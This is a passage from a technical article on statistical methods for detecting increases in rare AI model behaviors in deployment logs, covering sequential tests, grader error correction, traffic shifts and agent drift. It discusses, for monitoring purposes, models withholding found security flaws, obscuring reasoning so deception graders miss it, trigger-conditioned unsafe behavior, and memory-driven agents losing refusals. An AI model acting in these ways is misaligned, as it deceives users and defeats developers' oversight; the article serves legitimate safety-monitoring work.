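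A mixture takes less computation. The developer keeps several scores, each set for a different rate ratio, and averages the corresponding likelihood ratios. After a change, the component that best matches the new rate grows fastest and soon dominates the average. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, describes this as the way to handle an unknown new distribution, and notes that the number of components needed depends on the alarm threshold and on how far apart the old and new distributions are. The developer can calculate the extra detection delay with a framework that also relaxes the assumption of a perfectly steady baseline.

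### Tests that permit stopping at any time

This framework uses the e-process, a running measure of evidence against the null hypothesis (here, that the rate has not risen). An e-process never falls below zero. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 whenever the developer stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. Its value at that point is called an e-value. Statisticians often interpret an e-process as the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy or quitting time makes the gambler richer on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. A developer can therefore check an e-process after every interaction and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever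 raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues.

The likelihood ratio 2^k · e^(−n) is an e-process for the standing example. If the rate doubled at a model's release and the developer starts the test that day, the ratio reaches 20 after 8.4 million interactions on average. This is close to the 9 million of the fixed test, although about one run in ten takes more than twice as long. The reversed ratio, 2^(−k) · e^n, can rule out a doubling. If the rate has stayed at baseline, it reaches 20 after 9.8 million interactions on average. The option to stop at any time adds more to the required sample when no instances appear. This test then needs 3 million interactions to exclude a doubling, while the fixed test needs 1.5 million.

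Confidence sequences apply the same idea to intervals. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines one as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over unlimited time. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen in advance, whereas with a 95% confidence sequence there is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain it. The analyst can therefore use the data to decide when to stop and still keep the error guarantee (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026). A developer that computes ordinary intervals every day and announces success the first time one excludes a doubling of the rate does not have this guarantee.

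Continuous monitoring requires wider confidence intervals. After 10 million interactions with ten instances of the behavior, an ordinary two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 1.8 times the baseline rate, which rules out a doubling. One standard confidence sequence averages the likelihood over possible rates, using an exponential weighting whose mean is the baseline. Its upper limit on the same data is 2.2 times the baseline, so it doesn't rule out a doubling.

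An e-process that starts at release is slow to detect later changes. After 100 million interactions at the baseline rate, the logarithm of 2^k · e^(−n) has fallen to about −31. If the rate then doubled, the ratio would take another 87 million interactions to reach 20. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every step. Their e-detector is either the largest of these processes, which gives a CUSUM, or their sum, which gives a related rule called Shiryaev–Roberts. If the developer raises the alarm when the e-detector reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α. The sum never reaches a given threshold later than the maximum does.

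This guarantee requires much weaker assumptions than the classical CUSUM does. For yes-or-no data, the probability of an instance, given everything logged so far, can vary as long as it stays at or below a ceiling until the change. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose performance varied too much for a simple statistical model. They defined the old state as an average score difference of −1 or worse and looked for an improvement to better than +1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the e-detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A deployment log whose baseline varies from week to week is similar, provided the developer can justify the ceiling. Bursts still violate the condition, because after one instance the probability of another rises far above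 one in a million.

For the doubling, with logs in batches of a million and at least 1,000 batches between false alarms, the formula of Shin and colleagues gives an upper limit of about 25 million interactions on the average delay. With independent instances, the actual delay at this threshold is closer to 16 million, still longer than the 12.3 million for a CUSUM whose threshold uses the exact Poisson distribution. If the developer knows only that the rate ratio will be between 1.5 and 10, and uses a mixture, the upper limit for a doubling rises by about half, to about 38 million.

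### Slow drift and moving baselines

A behavior may also gradually become more frequent, for example through continual learning. If its rate grows 5% a month, it doubles in about 14 months.

Comparing each month with the one before is almost useless here. Detecting a 5% difference between two equal windows with 80% power takes about 5 billion interactions in each window. The middle service logs 30 million a month, so this comparison has 7% power, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. The behavior's rate could double through fourteen monthly rises of 5% without the developer ever finding a significant change from the previous month.

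The difference is much easier to detect against a fixed reference window from before the drift. Once the rate has doubled, 18 million interactions in each window are enough. If the middle service tests each later month against its first, the power passes 80% after about a year, when the rate has risen by about 75%.

Many monitoring systems instead use a rolling baseline, such as the average of the past three months, to keep the comparison up to date. Under steady drift, the baseline rises along with the rate. If the rate grows 5% a month, the current month stays at about 1.10 times the average of the previous three months and 1.35 times the average of the previous twelve, however long the drift continues. An alarm set to trigger at twice the average of the previous twelve months would therefore go off only by chance, even after the rate had risen tenfold.

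A rolling baseline disables a CUSUM in the same way. A CUSUM set to detect a doubling climbs on average only if the current rate is at least 1.44 times the baseline, and the rate never gets that far above the trailing year's average. With the original baseline, the ratio passes 1.44 in the eighth month, and chance clusters of instances often set off the alarm sooner. For the middle service, with one false alarm per billion interactions, an approximate calculation shows that the alarm is more likely than not to sound by the end of the sixth month, when the rate is up by a third. If the rate had not risen, the chance of a false alarm over the same period would be about 16%. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) treats changes after which the distribution keeps moving. It proposes a generalized CUSUM designed for the least favorable way the data could change,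 which under certain conditions has the smallest worst-case detection delay.

Replacing the reference at every model release can hide a gradual increase, just as a rolling baseline does. If ten releases each raise the rate by 7.2%, the rate doubles, but a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would need about 2.5 billion interactions per model to detect one of those increases. Keeping the oldest graded logs as a permanent reference avoids this problem, though over a year or more the users and their requests will also have changed.

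A developer can run both comparisons, using a recent baseline to detect sudden changes and the original baseline to detect slow drift. Splitting the permitted false alarms equally between two CUSUMs raises each threshold by ln 2, so detecting a doubling takes about 1.8 million more interactions.

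## How grader errors hide a rare behavior

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. When a behavior occurs once in a million interactions, even a very accurate grader can flag many more harmless interactions than instances of the behavior.

Let r be the behavior's true rate, s the grader's sensitivity (the share of true instances it flags) and f its false positive rate (the share of harmless interactions it flags). Then

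flagged rate = s·r + f·(1 − r).

When r is very small, 1 − r is almost exactly 1, so false flags add a nearly constant amount, f, to the flagged rate, whether or not the behavior becomes more frequent.

### A doubling among false flags

Suppose the grader catches every instance of the behavior and wrongly flags one harmless interaction in 10,000, or 100 per million. At the behavior's baseline rate of one in a million, the grader flags 101 interactions per million. If that rate doubles, it flags 102, an increase of only 1%.

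Detecting that increase takes about 625 million interactions by the square-root method, compared with 9 million for a perfect grader. The large service would log 625 million in six days, the middle service in about 21 months and the small service in 171 years. If the developer has to estimate the usual flagged rate from earlier logs, it needs about 1.25 billion interactions in each window.

| False positive rate | Flags per million, before and after a doubling | Interactions needed (about) | Rise in false positive rate that looks like a doubling |
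|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 9 million | |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 and 3 | 15 million | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 and 12 | 71 million | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 and 102 | 625 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 and 1,002 | 6.2 billion | 0.1% |

These figures hold only if the false positive rate stays constant. At a rate of one in 10,000, a 1% rise in the false positive rate adds one flag per million, as many as a doubling of the behavior does, and a 1% fall hides a doubling. A rise of half a percent would increase the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 34%. More traffic doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample also makes the test more sensitive to changes in the grader's errors.

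The false positive rate can shift even if the developer never changes the grader. If most false flags come from crime fiction, for example, a slight increase in the share of users writing it could raise the rate by 1%.

### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the formula for r gives an estimate of the true rate:

r = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when s equals f, because the test is then as likely to flag a healthy person as a sick one.

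For common conditions, the correction can be small. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and a 5.8% false positive rate. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons as vulnerable, and the correction raised this only to 26.5%. If just one add-on in a million had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged about 58,000 per million.

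For a one-in-a-million behavior, the correction subtracts the false positive rate from a flagged rate that is almost the same. Suppose the flagged rate is 101 per million and the false positive rate is actually 100. A developer that estimates the false positive rate at 95 would calculate a true rate of 6 per million. With an estimate of 105, it would get −4.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. When the flagged rate F and the false positive rate f are both small, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

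[F/n + f/m₀ + r²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of graded interactions, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless interactions and true instances in a set that people have labeled. In the central example, F and f are nearly equal, so m₀ matters as much as n. Even with unlimited graded traffic, bringing the standard error down to one per million would take human labels on 100 million harmless interactions.

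Actual validation sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which a classifier had labeled as similar or not. It estimated the classifier's error rates from 70 similar pairs and 94 dissimilar ones, three of which the classifier had wrongly labeled similar. That many examples are enough for a common feature. But even if a classifier for a rare behavior made no errors on 94 harmless examples, its developer could conclude only that the false positive rate was below 3.1%, or 31,000 per million.

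A small number of errors also makes the confidence interval unreliable. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it depends on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval instead.

A developer can detect a change without knowing f, as long as f stays constant, because subtracting one period's flagged rate from another's cancels it. But the developer needs f to work out the relative size of the change. One extra flag per million could be a doubling from 1 to 2 or a 10% rise from 10 to 11.

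### What missed instances do

A grader with 50% sensitivity and no false positives catches half of the instances, so detecting a doubling takes 18 million interactions instead of 9 million. Missing half of the instances increases the required traffic more when the grader also produces false positives. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless interactions, a doubling adds only half a flag per million interactions to about 100 false ones. Detecting it then takes about 2.5 billion interactions, four times as many as with a grader that catches every instance and has the same false positive rate.

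A change in the grader's sensitivity affects the number of true flags in the same way as a change in how often the behavior occurs. If sensitivity rises from 40% to 80%, the number of true flags doubles even though the model hasn't changed. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% while the behavior becomes twice as common, the number of true flags stays the same.

Low sensitivity can also make a system look free of problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied language-model judges of deployed agents that handle multi-turn transactions. The judges caught about a fifth of the known defect types, and in the main case they flagged nothing. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover a useful estimate from a count of zero when sensitivity is that low. For a judge that flags one case in ten, the study calculates a true rate of 29% to 56%, assuming no false positives. This is a rough illustration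 because it applies sensitivity measured per defect type to a rate measured per turn.

The estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) depend heavily on both kinds of error. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures for emotional reliance on ChatGPT were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

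OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect these numbers and that its estimates may change materially. It has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations, and it compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It reports the same rate, 0.01%, for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. If that were an uncorrected flagged rate, and the grader caught every real case but wrongly flagged one in 20,000 other messages, half the flagged messages would be false positives and the true rate would be 0.005%. If the grader had no false positives but missed half the real cases, the true rate would be 0.02%. OpenAI doesn't publish the error rates that would narrow this range.

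Rounding also hides changes. A rate that doubles from 0.007% to 0.014% rounds to 0.01% both times. OpenAI also says that future measurements may not be directly comparable with these, since its definitions and tools will change. A different percentage next year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users have changed.

### Checking every flag

In a two-stage design, the grader searches all the traffic, and people or a stronger model then check every interaction it flags. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of flags that are real:

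s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r)).

In the central example, this share is one in 101. The middle service would have about 101 flags a day, few enough for people to read. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they remove all the false flags, and detecting a doubling again takes 9 million interactions, or nine days of traffic. The reviewers would read about 900 flags in that time.

The large service would have 10,100 flags a day. Its reviewers could read a random tenth of them and still expect to confirm ten instances a day.

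Even an imperfect second check can help. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, one false positive per million interactions remains, and detecting a doubling takes about 15 million interactions. But reviewers have to achieve that 1% error rate on the interactions the first grader wrongly flagged, which are usually harder to judge than average. In Pinterest's measurements of harmful content, for example, false positives are typically borderline material and rarely benign, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026).

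Reviewers can also disagree about such cases. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether responses in its mental-health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If reviewers gradually become stricter, the confirmed count will change even if the model and the grader do not.

Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that violates its policies. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the model's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the central example, the false positive rate is 99% of the measured share. When the system raises an alert, Pinterest has the model label the same sample again, and specialists check the flagged items that most influence the estimate, before accepting that anything has changed.

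Reviewers who check the grader's flags can't recover instances it never flagged, and they can wrongly reject some that it caught. If the grader catches 80% of instances and reviewers correctly confirm 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 72%.

### Searching the unflagged interactions

To measure the misses directly, people have to read a random sample of unflagged interactions. By the rule of three, they would have to read about 3 million and find no instances to show with 95% confidence that the grader misses no more than one per million. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers also confirm one flagged instance per million interactions, this result shows only that the grader's sensitivity is at least about 50%. And if the grader actually misses one instance per 2 million interactions, the chance of finding none in 3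 million readings is only 22%.

A stronger model could read the logs faster, but its errors would need the same kind of check. No reader can find a behavior that leaves no trace in them.

Stratified sampling makes the search more efficient. The developer divides the unflagged interactions into groups by risk, for example by how close each came to being flagged. Reviewers read a larger share of the risky group, and the developer weights each group's result by that group's share of traffic. Suppose the riskiest 1% of unflagged interactions contains 90% of the misses. The best split gives that 1% about 23% of the readings, and the estimate is then as precise as one from six times as many readings of randomly chosen interactions.

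An upper bound on the misses is harder to obtain. With 30,000 clean readings from the riskiest 1%, the developer can show that misses in that group add less than one per million to the overall rate. Showing the same for the other 99% takes almost 3 million more clean readings. The developer can skip those readings only by assuming that the risk score places most misses in the riskiest 1%. That assumption is weakest for instances unlike those the grader detects.

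Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of this method. Pinterest samples each item with probability proportional to its views times a risk score, then divides each result by that probability to remove the bias. In production, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as sampling by views alone. In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, it made the confidence interval 46% narrower, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because the few low-scoring items in the sample then carry very large weights in the estimate.

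### Whether a grader stays the same

Language-model graders don't always give the same input the same label. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five models judge whether recorded agent runs complied with a safety policy. Even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness, identical reruns disagreed in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons. This randomness doesn't distort a trend if the average error rates stay constant, because the calculations already include it in s and f.

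Changes in the instructions are more serious because they can move the average. Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators agreed preserved its meaning. For one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond the ordinary disagreement between reruns. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The most capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes under the equivalent rewrites.

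Many of the test cases were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer reversals. But the main test used 500 cases and was designed to detect a shift of about 5 percentage points. A test would have to rule out a shift 50,000 times smaller to confirm that a false positive rate of one in 10,000 stays constant to within 1%.

A new version of a grader can score the same work very differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each. A formula that converted old scores to new ones could correct the shift in the average, but not the changes in how proposals scored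 relative to each other.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that grader severity changed in all five version updates it tested on student essays. The changes varied in direction and size, even within one model family, so a developer can't apply a standard adjustment for newer graders.

Keeping the same version name may not guarantee the same behavior either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports the same experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect present in May was absent from all eight runs in June. The researchers attribute the difference to an unannounced update, but they inferred the update from the results, and this is a single case.

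A developer can watch for such changes by regularly giving the grader a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these examples, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this with 200 examples and an e-process. When one Gemini judge was replaced with another, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on a second. When nothing had changed, an ordinary significance test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on the first dataset.

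The Gemini replacement changed average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A set of 200 examples is far too small to show a false positive rate rising from 100 to 101 per million, because at those rates the grader would wrongly flag only about 0.02 examples on average.

A developer that replaces a grader can learn more by running the old and new versions on the same logs and having people read every interaction that the two label differently. Only those interactions can make the versions' counts differ. On 9 million interactions, two graders that each flag about 900 would disagree on at most about 1,800. The developer should keep a fixed copy of the old grader so that it can run this comparison.

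Even an unchanged grader may judge one model's outputs more accurately than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured s − f, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, for a judge that marked biology answers as correct or incorrect. The difference was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores could rank the wrong model higher with high confidence.

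If a grader's sensitivity to a rare behavior were almost three times as high for a new version of a deployed model as for the old one, the behavior would appear almost three times as frequent after the update even if its true rate had not changed. The developer therefore has to measure sensitivity again for each new version. For a behavior that occurs once in a million interactions, collecting 100 natural instances for that test would take about 100 million interactions, even if the developer found every one.

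## Changes that more logs cannot reveal

Even with a perfect grader, the sample sizes depend on the assumptions that users keep sending the same kinds of request, that instances occur independently, that the behavior had a chance to appear, and that all the interactions come from one system. If one of these assumptions fails, a developer can draw the wrong conclusion about the model from a clear result in 9 million logged interactions.

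### When the traffic changes and the model does not

Suppose a behavior occurs 20 times per million interactions when users ask for help with code, and never in other traffic. If coding makes up 5% of interactions, the overall rate is 0.05 × 20, or 1 per million. If coding grows to 10%, the overall rate doubles even though the model's rate in coding hasn't changed. If coding instead shrinks to 2.5% while the model's rate in coding doubles to 40 per million, the overall rate stays at 1 per million and hides the change. In both cases, more logs would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading overall rate.

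Real traffic changes this much. The share of ChatGPT messages that seek information grew from 14% to 24% between July 2024 and July 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months, as The Decoder reports. Traffic can also change at the same time as a new model is released. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the range of topics individual participants raised with ChatGPT widened steadily, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o.

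The usual remedy is standardization. The developer calculates the rate within each segment of the traffic, then weights the segment rates by the same fixed shares in every period, normally those of the reference window. In the coding example, this gives the right answer both times (rates per million):

| Period | Coding share | Rate in coding | Overall rate | Standardized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
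| Reference window | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding grows | 10% | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding shrinks, model changes | 2.5% | 40 | 1 | 2 |

Without standardization, the overall comparison can show a difference in the opposite direction from the one within every segment, which is known as Simpson's paradox. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that this reversal is impossible when both sides of the comparison use the same segment weights.

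However, both periods must contain the segment. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the effect of different inputs from the effect of different outcomes on the same inputs, but it can compare outcomes only on inputs that occur in both datasets. If a developer releases a new tool together with a new model, the tool's users have no earlier rate to compare against. Detection also takes longer if the segment shrinks. Detecting a doubling from 20 to 40 per million takes 450,000 coding interactions, which requires 9 million interactions overall if coding makes up 5% of them and 18 million if it makes up 2.5%.

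Developers can standardize only by segments they have recorded. Suppose one coding session in five runs unattended, the behavior occurs 100 times per million interactions in those sessions and never in others, and the log doesn't mark which sessions are unattended. The rate in coding is again 20 per million. If the share of unattended sessions rises to two in five, that rate and the standardized rate both double, even though the model hasn't changed. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) gives several examples from online behavior in which hidden subgroups of users produced misleading overall trends.

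Recording more variables reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (Fenton, Neil and Constantinou, 2019) shows that, for any number of recorded variables, it is possible to simulate a trial in which a drug looks better in every combination of them but worse in every combination once one more variable is included. A developer can largely avoid the problem by randomly splitting live traffic between the old and new models, since both then receive nearly the same mix of interactions, including in segments that nobody recorded. This requires keeping the old model in service, and detecting a doubling of the behavior's rate takes about 18 million interactions with each model.

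### Instances that come from the same user

Bursts of instances from the same user raise the traffic needed because they increase the variance of the count. Suppose every affected user produces five instances. If the developer expects λ instances, the number of affected users has a mean and variance of λ/5. Each user adds five instances, which multiplies the variance by 25, so the variance of the count is 5λ instead of λ. The expected count needed to detect a doubling therefore rises from 9 to 45, and the traffic from 9 million interactions to about 45 million.

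Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect, a concept that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For clusters of equal size m, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the correction for clustering as a sliding scale. If observations in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, each counts in full.

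Even a tiny correlation between interactions from the same user matters when each user has many of them. If each user has 1,000 interactions, the five instances per affected user correspond to a correlation of only 0.004, but this multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by 1 + 999 × 0.004, or about 5.

Repeated answers from language models can be much more correlated. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. The shared prompts did make comparisons between the models more precise, because every model answered all of them. Replay can improve precision in the same way.

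Ignoring clusters also produces false alarms. In *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) simulated 1,000 clusters of very different sizes, as when some people use a website far more than others. A formula that treated all observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.0052, but the true standard error was 0.0090. A one-sided 5% test based on the smaller figure would raise a false alarm about 17% of the time.

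Uneven clusters increase the number of interactions needed more than even ones do. Suppose affected users still produce five instances on average, but nine in ten produce one and the tenth produces 41. The multiplier is the mean of the squared number of instances divided by the mean number, which is 34 here instead of 5. Detecting a doubling would take roughly 300 million interactions.

A developer can estimate the design effect from its own logs, but the estimate requires many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With a rare behavior, almost all the information comes from affected users, and at the baseline rate, 45 million interactions include only about nine such users.

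Counting affected users instead of instances is simpler. If users are independent of one another, the number affected follows the Poisson distribution, so the false-alarm rate is correct again. The developer still needs 45 million interactions. A developer that counted only users would also miss a rise from five to ten instances per affected user if the number of affected users stayed the same, so it should look at both counts.

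Without account identifiers, an analyst can't tell whether five affected interactions came from five users or from one. The logs studied by Williams and colleagues lacked these identifiers. Giving each user a random code would show which interactions came from the same user, but it would also make the logs less anonymous.

A news event or an edit to the system prompt can also affect many users at once. Real rates vary from week to week, and all the interactions in one week share that week's conditions. More traffic from the same weeks won't average out this variation, so the developer needs data from more weeks.

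### Situations that rarely occur

A behavior may occur only once per million interactions because the model seldom does it when it could, or because the model seldom has the chance. For example, the rate is one per million if ten interactions in every million offer an opportunity for the behavior and the model shows it in one of those ten.

A developer that can identify the opportunities can test this share directly. To detect a rise from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, it needs about 77 opportunities. If it raises the alarm when 13 or more of them show the behavior, the chance of a false alarm is 4.1% and the power is 79%. The 77 opportunities occur in about 7.7 million interactions, so the test needs nearly as much traffic as before, but the grader reads 77 cases instead of millions. This works best when the log records what is needed to identify the opportunities, such as which tools the model had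 available. If another language model has to find them, it must read all the traffic, and its errors affect the result.

A log may also contain no situation in which the behavior could occur. If 100 million interactions contain no instance of the behavior, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.03 per million on its rate for as long as the traffic stays the same. But if none of those interactions offered an opportunity for the behavior, the logs cannot rule out that the model would show it every time an opportunity arose.

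*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes an extreme version of this problem, in which an unsafe model responds exactly like a safe one unless a trigger is present. For example, engineers might test a self-driving car where snow is rare, and its owner might then drive it where snow is common. If a trigger appears once in 10 million interactions, the rule of three implies that it takes about 30 million interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

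Suppose a developer has only 1 million interactions from that traffic, and the trigger later appears in 1% of interactions. An unsafe model that always misbehaves when triggered would then misbehave in 10,000 interactions per million, while a safe one never would. There is a 90% chance that the earlier logs contain no trigger, in which case they look the same for both models. Srivastava's lower bound implies that any estimate of the later misbehavior rate will be off by at least 2,300 per million on average for at least one of the two models.

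More logs help reveal a change in behavior only if the situation that triggers it sometimes occurs in them, and no log includes the use of a tool that doesn't exist yet. Williams and colleagues raise the same problem for replaying old conversations, which may not elicit risks that come with a model's new abilities. Methods that search for rare triggers can reach some situations missing from the logs, but only those they can generate.

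### Agents that change one at a time

When all users share one model, a change in its weights reaches everyone, so the developer can pool all users' logs. An agent with its own memory can change while other agents stay the same. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes ReasoningBank, a system that extracts lessons from an agent's successes and failures and gives them to the agent in later tasks.

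*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that after one coding agent accumulated memory, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The study also found that specific incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such changes. Repeated summarizing is another source of drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how an agent that keeps rewriting its notes can gradually exaggerate a user's mild preference until it acts against what the user wanted. This can happen without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) is a benchmark for unsafe behavior that persists after an agent adapts to realistic use.

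Detecting a doubling from one instance per million takes 9 million interactions. An agent with 1,000 interactions a day would need almost 25 years to log that many, and it would keep changing during that time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which agents' behavior diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, or one day for this agent. That number is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and according to the survey, such drift produces no detectable anomaly at any single step. Even if the agent stayed the same for a year and showed no instance of the behavior, its 365,000 interactions would exclude only rates above 8 per million.

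Ten thousand such agents log 10 million interactions a day, so a pooled test could detect a doubling of their average rate within about a day. The average would double if every agent went from 1 to 2 instances per million interactions, or if one agent went from 1 to 10,000 per million (1% of its interactions) and the rest stayed the same. If the log records which agent produced each instance, the developer can easily tell these cases apart, because in the second case the changed agent would produce about ten instances a day. But if a single agent went only from 1 to 2 per million, neither the pooled logs nor its own would show the change.

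Pooling is valid when the agents share whatever may have changed, such as the weights or the system prompt, and no agent carries its own memory from one session to the next. Developers can also pool data to estimate the average across all agents, as long as they treat each agent as a cluster. A pooled result is not evidence that any particular agent with its own memory is unchanged. The opposite error is to draw conclusions about agents in general from many interactions with one agent. *GYROval* discusses this error as pseudoreplication, the treatment of repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units.

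A developer can get more evidence about one agent by copying it, including its memory, and testing the copies in parallel. The developer can pool the results because all the copies start with the same memory, and discarding the copies afterwards keeps the tests out of the original agent's memory. Eight independent harmful requests are enough to detect a change as large as the rise from 0.6% to 20.6%. If the developer raises the alarm when any request succeeds, the chance of a false alarm is 4.7% and the power is 84%.

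### What the logs leave out

Developers exclude some traffic from analysis and delete some, often for privacy reasons. Suppose a developer can't examine 30% of its traffic, and the behavior's rate there rises from 1 to 10 per million. The overall rate rises to 3.7 per million, while the rate in the logs it can examine stays at 1.

Traffic can also move out of the logs a developer examines. Anthropic (2026) reports that coding tasks continue to move from Claude.ai to its API. If a developer in that position studied only its chat logs, a behavior that occurs in coding tasks would seem to become rarer.

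Deletion distorts the measured rate when users delete interactions that show the behavior more often than they delete others. Suppose users delete 10% of ordinary interactions but half of those that show the behavior. If the true rate is 1 per million, the rate in the remaining logs is about 0.56 per million. If the true rate doubles and users now delete three quarters of the affected interactions, the rate in the remaining logs is still about 0.56 per million.

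Deng and colleagues deal with a related problem, comparing a website's figures for two weeks when many people visit in only one of them. Active users are more likely to appear in both weeks, so the missing users are not a random sample. The researchers record whether each user was present each week, which lets them calculate the uncertainty of the comparison correctly without modeling why people were absent. This doesn't tell them what the absent users would have done, so the method wouldn't recover the instances in deleted conversations.

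Automated analysis can cover some private traffic without exposing it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's usage reports come from a system that examines how people use Claude without revealing the content of individual conversations. A developer could count a rare behavior in a similar way and keep only the totals, but it would have to run the count before users delete their conversations.

A model can produce the same logged text for different reasons. For example, a model asked to check a program for security flaws may report none because it found none, or because it found one and withheld it. If the two cases produce the same responses with the same probabilities, the total variation distance between their log distributions is zero. The earlier bound then limits the power of any test to its false-alarm rate, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have 5% power even on a billion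 interactions.

Logged reasoning can separate such cases only if it reveals what the model was doing. Williams and colleagues warn that graders for deception often depend on such revealing reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly, skip steps or learn to obscure their intent. If that happened, instances could disappear from the count while the behavior continued.

Researchers can also estimate a behavior's rate with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Srivastava gives a formula for a sufficient number of samples. For an error of at most one per million with 95% confidence, that number is about 100 trillion, even with a perfect probe. The formula does not assume that the behavior is rare, so the number actually needed could be far smaller.

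### What constructed tests can replace

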